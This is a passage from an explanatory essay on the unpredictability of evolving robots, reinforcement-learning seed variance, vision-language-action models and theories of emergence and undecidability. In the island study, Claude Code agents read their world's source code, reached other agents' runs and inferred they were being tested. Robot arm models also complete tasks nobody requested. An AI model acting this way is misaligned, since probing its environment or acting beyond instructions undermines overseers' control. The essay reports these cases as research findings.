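The order of events probably mattered because signals and responses evolve together. If robots in an early generation happen to emit green while they wander, and others happen to respond usefully, selection preserves both habits. A blue food signal can evolve later without disturbing them. If the food signal becomes common first, stray green light brings no benefit and dies out. This dependence of the final result on the order of chance events is called historical contingency.

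The averages in the upper rows are weaker evidence for this account than they look. Wischmann and colleagues sorted the populations by outcome and then compared their earlier generations, so some difference was bound to appear at some point. The blocking tests are more convincing because they measured each light's effect at the time. The light away from food was already useful in the second generation of the nine two-signal populations, but it never made a significant difference in the other 11.

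An observer might therefore be able to tell very early what kind of signalling a population will evolve, even if nobody can predict it before evolution begins. Researchers could test this by classifying new populations at generation 10 and counting how often the forecast is correct at generation 1,000.

### The less efficient strategy won

Wischmann and colleagues then made the populations compete by putting ten robots from one population and ten from another in the same arena. They paired all 20 populations with each other in 760,000 tests. The previous 1,000 generations of evolution had not rewarded robots for doing well among robots from other populations. Scores fell by 43.6% in the one-signal populations but only by 16.1% in the two-signal ones, so the two-signal populations, which had scored lower before, now scored higher.

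Wischmann and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between efficiency and robustness. Conflicting colour meanings may be part of the reason. For example, if blue means food in a one-signal population but "no food here" in its two-signal opponent, the one-signal robots would drive towards opponents that were nowhere near food. If this is right, one-signal populations should do much worse against opponents that use the colours in the opposite way than against those that use them in the same way.

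An engineer who tested the 20 populations separately and chose the highest scorer would probably have picked a one-signal population. But if the robots later had to share the arena with others, a two-signal population would usually have been the better choice.

### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He expected very different animals, because small accidents early on would change the course of evolution. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, has argued that most problems have few good solutions, so a replay would produce many familiar results. He points to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently.

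The robots give some support to both Conway Morris and Gould. All 20 populations evolved a light signal at the food, as Conway Morris would expect, but about half evolved a second signal and the rest did not, a variation Gould would expect. Someone who had seen these runs could confidently predict that the next population would signal food, but could do little better than chance at predicting the light's colour or whether a second signal would evolve.

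The convergence is less impressive than it would be in nature, because all the robots had the same body, the same 36 connections and the same arena. Twenty successes are also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14%.

Each population began with its own 100 random genomes, while Gould imagined returning to the same starting point, so the split is also not quite a replay in his sense. Because the second signal already mattered in the second generation, the founding genomes may have determined some of the outcomes. Restarting one founding population 20 times, with different random seeds for the later events, would separate the effect of the founding genomes from that of later random mutations.

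Biologists can also restart evolution from an earlier generation of bacteria, because bacteria survive freezing. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Richard Lenski reported that one of 12 populations of *E. coli* had evolved the ability to feed on citrate after more than 30,000 generations. When they restarted evolution from frozen samples, the ability tended to reappear only in bacteria from later generations, so it had apparently depended on earlier mutations. A simulation that saves its genomes could test much faster whether a robots' signal also depended on earlier mutations.

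### Five signals in a particular order

Marocco and Nolfi (2006), in *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, traced how one signal makes another possible. Four identical robots had to find two target areas and settle two in each. They could emit a signal between 0 and 1, which other robots detected from up to a metre away. Each robot in a target area earned the team 0.25 points, but a third robot in the same area cost a full point. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, for 2,000 generations each, and followed the ancestors of the final winner in the most successful run:

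- Generation 1: Robots outside the areas emitted one signal when alone (A) and another when they detected each other (B). Signal B changed their paths in a way that helped them find an area.
- Generations 2–7: Robots began to stay in an area by turning on the spot.
- Generations 8–14: A robot alone in an area emitted a signal that attracted others (C). Robots that detected C nearly stopped signalling themselves (D).
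- Generations 15–20: Two robots in the same area emitted a signal that kept others away (E).

Signal C already attracted other robots before generation 8, but a robot in an area stopped emitting it as soon as another came within range. The signal became useful only when the approaching robot fell silent. Attracting others to an area was also of little use until robots could stay there.

For most of the remaining generations, the five signals kept their functions while their values drifted. A population can gradually change its attracting signal as long as the response changes with it. From about generation 1,700 the values spread further apart and the robots did slightly better. Marocco and Nolfi suggest that such interactions could lead to open-ended evolution, but the number of signals did not grow after generation 20.

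Marocco and Nolfi report that the other nine runs were qualitatively similar, although the signal values and the lengths of the phases varied considerably. This resembles the Talking Heads, where one could guess many of the meanings but not the words. In the Lausanne results, by contrast, the functions of the signals varied too. However, Marocco and Nolfi describe only the best run in detail and do not say how many runs passed through each stage. Without those counts, a split like the one between one and two signals would be easy to overlook.

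When robots could not detect each other's signals, they still solved the task in 36.7% of trials after 2,000 generations, compared with 67.5% when they could.

### Robots without a signalling device

All these robots had a lamp or transmitter and a matching sensor, so their designers could predict that any communication would probably use them. Quinn (2001) objected in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels* that such models cannot explain how communication begins. Robots with a dedicated channel are already equipped to communicate, whereas the first signals must have come from behaviour that had some other use.

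Quinn's simulated robots had to coordinate their movements using only wheels and proximity sensors. According to Marocco and Nolfi (2006), they evolved to stay close together while moving, using a primitive form of communication through their bodies. Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System*, extended the approach to physical robots that moved in formation and took on different roles. Because the robots were identical, their roles had to come from their interactions.

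Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011) noted in *The origins of communication revisited* that nobody had replicated Quinn's result. They gave differently designed agents a similar task and saw similar behaviour, but could not say whether it was communication. This is much harder to establish when a robot's movement is also its signal than when it signals with a lamp. Wischmann and colleagues could switch off a light without changing the rest of the robot's behaviour, but blocking a movement signal stops the robot from moving, so the team will fail whether or not it was communicating.

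### The metamachines of 2026

Most evolutionary experiments with signals keep the robot's body fixed. The preprint *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which a program also chose the body. The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. The robots are made of legs that are themselves small robots. Each leg has two rods joined by a sphere, which contains a motor, a battery, sensors and a computer. A leg can roll, turn and jump by itself.

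Two legs can connect in 435 distinct ways, and up to five can form hundreds of billions of bodies. The same part can become a leg, a tail or a piece of spine depending on where it sits. The robots walked outdoors on sand, mud and tree roots, and could get up after being turned over. They could also keep moving after losing legs, though Yu and colleagues had trained the controller on examples of robots with missing legs before testing it on amputations it had not encountered.

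News reports presented the bodies as products of evolution. In Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), Sam Kriegman, who led the work, refers to mutation and selection and to "survival of the fittest". Live Science goes further with the headline *AI compressed billions of years of evolution into seconds*. The paper's method is Bayesian optimisation, which has no parents or offspring. A neural network first learns to describe each body with eight numbers. The program then estimates how well bodies with different combinations of these numbers would perform, picks a promising one, trains a controller for it by reinforcement learning, and uses the result to improve its estimates.

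One could still restart this search many times and compare the bodies it produces, but the paper's main text includes no such comparison. Yu and colleagues built three of the designs, with three, four and five legs. The differences between them do not show that the search is unpredictable, because the three-legged design came from searches with extra rules that favoured tall, symmetrical bodies. Yu and colleagues do report that the three designs ranked in the same order of speed in simulation and in reality, a match that chance alone would produce one time in six.

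If repeated searches arrived at the same body, the eight-number description might be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues could not find any combination of numbers that produced their hand-designed four-legged robot. When they encoded and then decoded it, the result had a longer spine and only one hind leg. Every run would share this limitation, so reaching the same body repeatedly would not prove that it was the best one available.

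## Random seeds, real hardware and today's trained robots

Restarting a learning program rarely produces exactly the same result, even when the code hasn't changed. Engineers can remove the differences that come from the software, but they can only reduce those that come from the robot's body and surroundings.

### Why two runs diverge

Reinforcement learning programs make random choices throughout training. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists the ones common to most programs that use neural networks. The network starts with random connection strengths, or weights. The program tries random actions to explore and draws random samples from its stored experiences to update the network. The surroundings may also include random events. In a simulation, engineers can repeat all these choices by fixing the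 random seeds.

The computer can also add variation. Neural networks usually run on graphics processors, which carry out many calculations in parallel and may combine the results in a different order each time. The order matters because computers round their results. In ordinary double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, but 0.6 if the last two are. Such a small difference usually has no visible effect, but it can change which action the program picks when two have almost equal estimated values. From then on, the robot learns from different experiences.

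A physical robot adds causes that no seed controls.

| Cause | How it makes runs differ | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices in the program | The robot explores and learns in a different order | Fix the seeds |
| Order of parallel calculations | Rounding errors differ | Force a fixed order, which can slow training |
| Another computer or software version | The same instruction may give a slightly different number | Keep the machine and the versions |
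| Sensor noise | Two readings of the same scene differ | Average several readings, which reduces the noise |
| Delays | The program acts on an image that is out of date by a varying amount | Use a fixed control rate, though some variation remains |
| Battery | Voltage falls as the battery drains, which can weaken the motors | Use mains power, or start every run fully charged |
| Wear and friction | Gears loosen, rubber feet become smooth, and joints move more easily when warm | Replace parts and warm up the joints, though the exact earlier state is gone |

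A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a centimetre in 20 milliseconds, so an image that arrives 20 milliseconds late can cause it to knock over a cup it would otherwise have gripped.

Wear and heat also build up over a series of runs. If engineers test one program in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may do worse only because the robot is hotter and more worn. Alternating the two programs prevents most of this bias. The 200 simulated play-mat runs avoided such problems because they all used one statistical model of the robot.

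### What exact replay proves

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone removed all the software variation from a program that learned the Atari game Breakout. They gave each source of random choices its own seeded generator and switched the graphics processor to deterministic calculations. Separate training runs then produced networks with identical weights. But the same program produced different learning curves on two machines. An exact replay therefore requires the same experimental conditions, code and seeds.

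Exact replay shows that the program, the seeds and the machine together determine the outcome, but that outcome may still have been unpredictable before the first run. An engineer who replays a run of 20 million steps knows how it will end only because somebody has already run it.

Replay is still useful because it lets researchers change one thing at a time. Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks in groups of five, where the networks in each group differed in only one source of variation, such as the exploratory actions or the initial weights. They found that a single source could substantially affect performance.

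Engineers can record every sensor reading from a physical robot and feed the recording back into its program. If they have also fixed the seeds and calculations, the program will make the same decisions again, so they can find out why the robot turned left. They can't use the recording to find out what would have happened if a modified program had turned right, because the readings after that point describe what followed the left turn.

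Exact replay is also hard to guarantee in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length guide to the field, warns that the standard setting for deterministic calculations may not cover every operation. It says researchers should be able to trace how they ran the experiment, measure how much the runs vary, and check that their conclusions don't depend on a single seed, but it doesn't require identical runs for a result to count as reproducible.

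### How much the seed matters

For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah-like robot to run, using a standard algorithm called TRPO. They ran the program ten times, changing only the random seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms, and a reader who saw them labelled "old method" and "new method" would have concluded that one method was better.

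Henderson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference, which would normally mean that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 600 experiments. That cannot be true of dividing these ten runs at random, because there are only 126 ways to divide them into two groups of five, so even the most extreme division has a chance of 1 in 126. Both groups came from the same program, so any difference between them was due to chance. The experiment is better treated as evidence that a standard statistical test on averages of five runs can mislead researchers.

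Yet according to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five or fewer runs with different random seeds. Henderson and colleagues add that some researchers reported only their best runs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs will on average score about 0.74 standard deviations above the mean of all ten, without any improvement to the program.

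Besides the seed, details of the code were a hidden cause of variation. Henderson and colleagues compared three published implementations of TRPO on the same running task, with the same network size. The implementations' average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Running more seeds would not remove this variation, because it comes from details that the name "TRPO" doesn't specify.

In 2019 Lynnerup and colleagues took up the same problem with physical robots and argued for a standardised evaluation with suitable measures and proper statistics. This matters even more with physical robots than in simulation, because a laboratory can run a simulation on a thousand computers overnight but may own only one robot arm.

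Recent work still finds large differences between seeds. For example, some of the ten command-following robots mastered the two swapped commands and others did not. A designer who had trained only one of them could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

### Hide-and-seek

The experiments on seeds measured how well a program learned a known task, which is a separate question from whether the same unexpected strategies appear each time. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at the AI company OpenAI in which simulated agents played hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers could not move at first,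 which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned a point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite.

Nobody rewarded the agents for using the boxes or ramps. Their strategies developed in this order:

1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together or against walls and locking them.
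3. After about 100 million games, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before the seekers could move.
5. After 380 million games, seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The researchers call this "box surfing".
6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building their shelter.

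Baker and colleagues expected locking the ramps to be the last strategy and were surprised by box surfing and the defence against it. This is better evidence than a general report of surprise because they say exactly where they expected the sequence to end, although they reported that expectation only after the experiment.

Box surfing was possible because an agent could propel itself whether or not it was touching the ground. If it stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved too. The rule was in the simulator, so somebody could have found the trick by asking what would happen if an agent propelled itself while standing on a box. The final defence, in which hiders locked the boxes, was easier to predict. Hiders had already learned to lock ramps, so anyone who had seen seekers ride boxes could have guessed it.

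The order of the strategies is also less surprising than the strategies. Seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a shelter to enter, and hiders gain nothing by locking ramps until seekers use them. Each strategy changes what the other team has to learn, and the researchers call the resulting series of lessons an autocurriculum.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents three times with different seeds and described the results using the same six stages. Even if all three runs went through every stage, the 95% lower bound on the true share of such runs would be only 37%. Learning took more games when each agent had its own network instead of sharing one, but all six stages still appeared, which is some further evidence that the sequence is repeatable.

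Changes to the set-up made more difference. When the researchers varied the arena less from game to game, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned to run around with boxes as shields. Training also failed to converge when the program used much less experience for each update. The sequence is therefore a regular result of this arena and training method, but it might not recur in a similar game.

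Baker and colleagues also compared the game with a simple form of curiosity, which rewarded a single agent for reaching situations it had rarely seen. If the program counted only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved them around a lot. If it also counted their rotation and speed, the agent moved them much less, presumably because small changes in rotation or speed already counted as new. The designers therefore had to choose what counted as new to get useful behaviour. Competition did not require this choice, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the arena allows a limited range of strategies and probably would not produce more than the six.

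### Robot models trained on demonstrations

Many of today's robots learn in a less open-ended way. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), engineers typically train these models on large collections of robot demonstrations that pair images and movements with an instruction stating the goal. The model learns to copy the demonstrated movements.

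Most such models are not open-ended learners. People choose and demonstrate the tasks, and the models usually stop learning before anyone uses them. They may still carry out instructions that were not in their training data, and they can do things their users do not expect, but they do not set themselves new goals or practise reaching them.

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a model receives no instruction. They used six trained models from five model families in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm could carry out any of ten tasks. They ran each model from the same 200 starting positions of the objects, changing only the instruction. The arm counted as staying still if, within 300 steps, it moved less than 5 centimetres, touched nothing and completed no task.

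With an empty instruction, the arm moved in all 1,200 runs. Five of the six models often completed a task that nobody had requested.

| Model | Completed the right task when instructed | Completed some task with no instruction | Most common unrequested task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 94% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, trained further by Jang and colleagues | 92.5% | 63% | Wine bottle on rack |
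| Evo-1 | 92% | 56.5% | Bowl on plate |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96% | 43.5% | Bowl on top of cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | Bowl on plate |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | Turning on the stove |

SmolVLA rarely finished anything, but in 198 of its 200 runs the arm went to the stove and touched it before any other object.

Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T models impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The arm still moved in all 400 runs, and it completed one of the ten kitchen tasks in 61% of runs with one model and 73% with the other. When the instruction named a different feasible task, the models carried it out in 92% and 96% of runs, so the instruction did determine which task the arm performed.

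This behaviour would probably surprise a user, but engineers could have predicted much of it. Every demonstration shows a robot carrying out a task, and some engineers delete the moments when it stands still. The models had therefore seen no examples in which the right response was to wait. One of the hypotheses Jang and colleagues proposed was that the models would carry out unrequested tasks, and they cite earlier experiments in which models had carried out a default task without a meaningful instruction.

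Models can also learn to guess the task from the scene. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained on camera images without instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs over 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that also received instructions. If an arrangement of objects nearly always accompanies the same task in training, a model can do well without using the instructions. Models differ in how much they rely on the scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports tests with blank instructions in scenes where the objects made the task fairly clear. One model still succeeded in 96% of runs, π0.5 in 31.6% and SmolVLA in none, though all three succeeded in at least 89% with the proper instruction.

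### The same start with different outcomes

Jang and colleagues repeated the main GR00T tests with other random seeds for the movements. With an empty instruction, the same model and starting position led to the same outcome under two seeds in 47–65% of cases. If the starting position made no difference, about 26–38% of outcomes would match by chance, judging by how often each task occurred overall. Knowing the starting position therefore helps predict what the arm will do, but far from perfectly.

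The overall rates were much more stable. For the GR00T model the researchers had trained themselves, the share of runs in which it completed a task varied by 10.5 percentage points between seeds. An engineer could confidently predict that this model would often carry out an unrequested task, but not which task it would do in the next run.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies and calculated the effect of a fourth:

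- They put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. It did not keep the arm still with any model. With SmolVLA it also reduced success on proper instructions from 75.5% to 1%.
- They added a gate that compared the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction. If the two plans were nearly the same, the gate held the arm still. This worked well for five models. For π0.5, it blocked 22% of proper instructions but let through 34% of runs with the meaningless instruction "xxx".
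- They trained a GR00T model further, replacing 15% of the instructions with empty or irrelevant text and teaching the model to hold still in those cases.
- They calculated what would happen if a switch blocked all movement when there was no instruction. This would solve the problem of empty instructions, but "do something" and "xxx" would still get through.

The gate needs to distinguish a real difference between two plans from random variation. Jang and colleagues gave each model the same instruction ten times from each of 50 starting positions, with a different seed each time. The ten plans from each position make 45 pairs, which gave 2,250 distances between plans that differed only by chance. The gate let the arm move only if a plan's distance from the empty-instruction plan was greater than 95% of those distances.

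How often the arm stayed still after the extra training depended strongly on the seed. The researchers repeated the training with three seeds, and none of the models completed a task in 1,800 runs with "do something", "xxx" or no instruction. Depending on the wording, the arm stayed still in 87.5–100% of runs with the first seed, 1–57% with the second and 25–81% with the third. In nearly all the other runs it drifted slowly without touching anything. An engineer who had tried only the first seed might have reported that the problem was almost solved. None of the three models stayed still when the instruction named an absent object, such as a banana, so they had learned to recognise text that did not look like a task but not to check whether a task was possible.

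All these results come from one simulated kitchen with no worn gears, delayed images or people, and none of the ten tasks was hazardous. The experiment shows that the models output movements even without a valid instruction. How often this would cause harm depends on the physical robot, the objects near it and whether someone has installed a switch.

### Thirteen agents on an island

*Is this machine playing?*, a study by researchers at MIT, describes 13 software agents with simulated bodies. Like the curious robot on the play mat, they had no assigned task. Each agent was the coding assistant Claude Code, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, and could type commands to walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. Its simulated island had raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring.

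The researchers left each agent alone on its own copy of the island for 30 hours. Every hour they restored the island and started a new session of the assistant, but the agent kept its written notes. The language model's weights never changed, so anything an agent learned had to be in those notes. The researchers gave the agent no specific task, but they could expect it to do something because the instructions described it as curious and easily bored, and an automatic message prompted it to continue whenever it stopped.

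The agents built towers, climbed, drew patterns with cubes and invented versions of basketball and bowling. Almost all of them discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. The designers had hidden this effect to see whether the agents would find it, so they had anticipated the discovery.

Another discovery surprised the designers. If an agent threw a block in mid-jump, the block gained speed from the jump and flew much higher than one thrown from the ground. The designers did not know that their simulator allowed this. They had asked another AI program to build the world, and it had written the rule into the code although their description did not mention it. Anyone who had read that part of the code could have predicted the trick.

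The trick was also repeatable. In 13 runs, six or seven agents found it. The study gives both numbers, perhaps because the researchers counted the agents' notes in two ways. With so few runs, either number means the true rate could be anywhere from about one in five to four in five. The agents tested the effect themselves, for example by comparing throws from the ground and from mid-jump at the same speed and angle. When the researchers later removed every mention of the trick from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the island's highest point, up from 60 seconds.

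In early trials, the agents did other things the researchers had not planned for. Some read the source code that defined their world, and some found and interacted with other agents' runs. A few inferred from the names of nearby folders that they were part of an experiment. The researchers then isolated each agent from the other runs, the simulator's code and the internet. The researchers give no counts for these events, so the events are case reports, unlike the discovery of the throw.

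All 13 agents started with the same island and the same notes, but they went on to behave differently. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform and drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Eight others reached the highest point. Claude Opus 4.7, which ran the agents, also classified their activities, so it would be worth having people check a sample of the labels. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind the behaviour.

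The island returned to its original state every hour, so an early accident could have a lasting effect only through the notes. Agent 7, for example, wrote that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The claim was false, and in later tests the agent built unusually low towers. When the researchers deleted it from the notes, the agent's towers became significantly taller.

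The researchers recorded every run in enough detail to watch it again from any moment, but a recording cannot show what an agent would have done if it had written a different note. To find out how much an agent's early notes determine its later behaviour, researchers could save the notes after ten hours, restart the agent from them 20 times, and count how many of the restarted agents take up the same activities.

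## How far the unpredictability goes in theory

Restarting an agent 20 times can't show whether anyone could have predicted its behaviour without running it. Theorists have approached that question with arguments based on chaos, computations that have no shortcut, and undecidability.

### Small errors that grow

The argument from chaos has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can measure a robot's starting state exactly.
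2. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially.
3. After some time, the error is as large as the differences one wanted to predict.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the outcome beyond that time, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast two nearby paths separate. UC Santa Cruz's *Lyapunov exponents*, a course note, defines a system as chaotic if its motion stays within bounds and at least one of its exponents is positive. An initial error δ grows to about δ·e^(λt) after time t. If Δ is the largest error one can accept, the prediction horizon is

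t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose λ is 1 per second, the initial error is a millionth of a metre and the acceptable error is one metre. The horizon is then ln(1,000,000), or about 14 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 7 seconds. Predicting a minute ahead would require measuring the starting position to about 10⁻²⁶ metres, far smaller than a proton.

Rounding in a computer has the same effect. *On the relation between reliable computation time, float-point precision and the Lyapunov* (2014) gives the time for which a simulation of a chaotic system stays reliable as (ln B/λ)K + C, where K is the number of digits, B is their base and C depends on the equation. With λ at 1 per second, each binary digit adds 0.7 seconds, so the 53 binary digits of double precision give about 37 seconds plus C. An engineer can easily add digits to a calculation, but measuring more precisely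 is harder.

Whether a robot is chaotic depends on its surroundings and its program. A simple robot could drive straight ahead and rebound from obstacles at the angle a ball would. Between flat walls, an error in its direction stays the same size, so the error in its position grows only in proportion to the distance it travels. If the obstacles are round posts 20 centimetres wide and a metre apart, each rebound multiplies a small error by about 20. An error of 0.1 millimetres grows to 2 millimetres by the second post and more than 4 centimetres by the third, so the robot may hit the third post on a different side or miss it.

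A program can also shrink errors. A robot that steers towards a light will reach it from many starting positions, so premise 2 fails for that part of its behaviour. An engineer can check whether errors grow or shrink in a simulated robot by running it twice from almost the same position and measuring how fast the two paths separate.

A single value of λ can mislead, though, because errors in different directions can grow at very different rates over a fixed time (Ziehmann et al., 2000). For the robot among the posts, an error in its heading matters much more than an error along its path. Strictly, the formula also applies only to infinitesimal errors, as noted in *So what's the problem?*, a student project from the University of Alaska Fairbanks.

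In some systems, unlike in the formula, there may be a limit to how far ahead one can predict, however small the initial error. Palmer (2024) writes that the equations of fluid flow seem to have such a limit. This could happen if smaller errors grew faster. If the first thousandfold improvement in measurement added 4 seconds to the horizon, the next 2, the next 1 and so on, all the improvements together would never add more than 8 seconds. Such a limit could matter for a robot that flies through turbulent air, but there is little reason to expect one for an arm pushing boxes on a table.

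The usual reply to the argument from chaos is that chaos rules out only long-run deterministic predictions. *Lyapunov exponents* (2022), an introductory article, explains that one can still make deterministic predictions about a chaotic system in the short run and statistical predictions in the long run. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet anyone with a thermometer can make a good guess at what the temperature will be in ten minutes. Similarly, all 200 simulated play-mat robots reached a period of successful biting, although their random choices led them there by different routes.

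This reply works well for air, which settles into a stable state. A robot that keeps learning may not settle, so its behaviour in the first hour may not reliably predict its behaviour in the tenth. Comparing many robots of the same age avoids this problem, but only for ages that some robots have already reached. Averages also give little help in predicting whether a particular robot will knock over a particular cup.

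### Processes without a shortcut

Even if someone knows the starting state exactly and nothing happens by chance, prediction may still be slow. One can find the day of the week a million days from now by dividing by seven instead of counting through the days, but some processes seem to have no such shortcut.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses this idea to define emergence. In a system whose small parts change according to a rule, a large-scale feature is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state, any outside influence and any chance events. Unlike the emergence test of Ronald and colleagues, this definition doesn't depend on whether anyone is surprised.

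His simplest example is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of square cells. At each step, a dead cell becomes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" of five cells moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so on an empty grid it will have moved 250,000 cells after a million steps. The "R pentomino" also has five cells, but it spreads irregularly and throws off gliders. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow forever, and it settled down after 1,103 steps.

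Stephen Wolfram's related idea, computational irreducibility, concerns the complete state of a system. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that if a process is irreducible, the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to calculate all million steps. To conclude from this that a learning robot is unpredictable, one must also assume that the robot is an irreducible process and that calculating every step does not count as predicting.

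The premise that a robot's behaviour is irreducible is hard to establish, because someone would need to show that no shorter calculation gives the same result. Pointing out that the robot's program is complicated is not enough. Bedau concedes that he knows no proof that the fate of the R pentomino requires simulation. He thinks such claims can still have strong empirical support, but that support is largely that people have failed to find a shortcut. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, likewise only "strongly suspects" that the overall behaviour of human brains is irreducible.

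Philosophers also disagree about whether weak emergence belongs to the world or to our knowledge of it. Bedau argues that even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that a definition based on what one can derive can only describe knowledge. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, addresses this kind of worry by defining emergence as the incompressibility of a simulation, which does not depend on human abilities. A programmer who wants to know what a robot will do has to do the same calculation on either view.

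The premise that a simulation is not a prediction is weaker. Bedau says that a simulation allows prediction in principle, though he notes that some people would refuse to call it a prediction because it just follows the process step by step. But computers produce weather forecasts by simulating the weather step by step, and those are still predictions. A simulation can predict an event if it finishes before the event happens and is accurate enough.

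Physical robots are slow, so a simulation can finish first. The AIBO on the play mat needed about a second for each action. Irreducibility fixes how many steps a calculation needs, but not how long each step takes. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than the robot covers 20 hours of learning in 12 minutes. A software agent may have no physical delays to skip, so predicting it requires a faster computer or a head start.

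Accuracy is a bigger obstacle. Bedau counts every accident as an external condition, and nobody can list in advance each time a foot will slip or a visitor will walk past. In a chaotic system, even a tiny omission can make the simulation diverge from what the robot does. One simulation then shows one thing the robot might do, and many simulations with different accidents show a range.

### Shortcuts for rough answers

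Even if there is no shortcut to a process's exact state, there may be one to a less detailed description of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single symbol and looked for a new rule that predicted the symbols correctly. Simplifying the row and then running the new rule had to give the same result as running the original rule and then simplifying.

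They found a rule of this sort for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if one divides the row into blocks of three and writes 1 only for solid blocks, meaning those with three 1s, the blocks follow a much simpler rule: a block stays at 1 only if both its neighbours are also 1. A run of solid blocks therefore loses one block from each end at every step of the new rule, or every three steps of the original. If the only solid blocks are 100 in a row, one can calculate by division that none will be left after 150 original steps.

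The shortcut does not show where individual 1s will be or help predict other features, and nobody can choose which features will have shortcuts. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify the remaining 16 automata and did not know whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper.

Bedau describes a less artificial example, a model of evolution in which simulated agents searched for resources and both their strategies and their mutation rates could evolve. Earlier runs with fixed mutation rates had shown that populations did best just below the rate at which their genes became disordered. The researchers therefore expected evolving rates to fall into that range, from about 0.1% to 1%, and they did. When the researchers scrambled every agent's strategy at step 333,333 of one run, the mutation rate rose sharply and later fell back, also as expected. Bedau calls this behaviour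 weakly emergent because nobody could derive it from the rules without simulations. But the researchers had predicted its general course from the earlier runs, without knowing what any individual agent would do.

### Questions that no program can always answer

The argument from undecidability doesn't depend on measurement errors or slow computers. It begins with the fact that some programs finish and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts. One that keeps adding 1 to a counter does not, if its memory is unlimited. The halting problem is to write a checker that takes any program and any input and always works out correctly whether the program will halt. Turing's work of 1936 established that this is impossible:

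1. Suppose somebody has written such a checker, H.
2. Use H to build a program D. When D receives the text of a program p, it uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text as input.
3. If the result is "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If the result is "runs forever", D halts.
4. Give D its own text. If H's result is "halts", D runs forever. If H's result is "runs forever", D halts. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

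In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program does. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's input and output that some programs have and others lack, such as giving the answer 0 for every input. For any such property, no checker can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

The proof turns each such question into the halting problem. Suppose that a program q has the property and that programs that never halt lack it. For any program p and input x, one can write a new program that first runs p on x, throws away the result and then does whatever q does. If p halts, the new program behaves like q and has the property. If p runs forever, the new program never reaches q and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If programs that never halt have the property, one can use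 the same argument on its opposite.)

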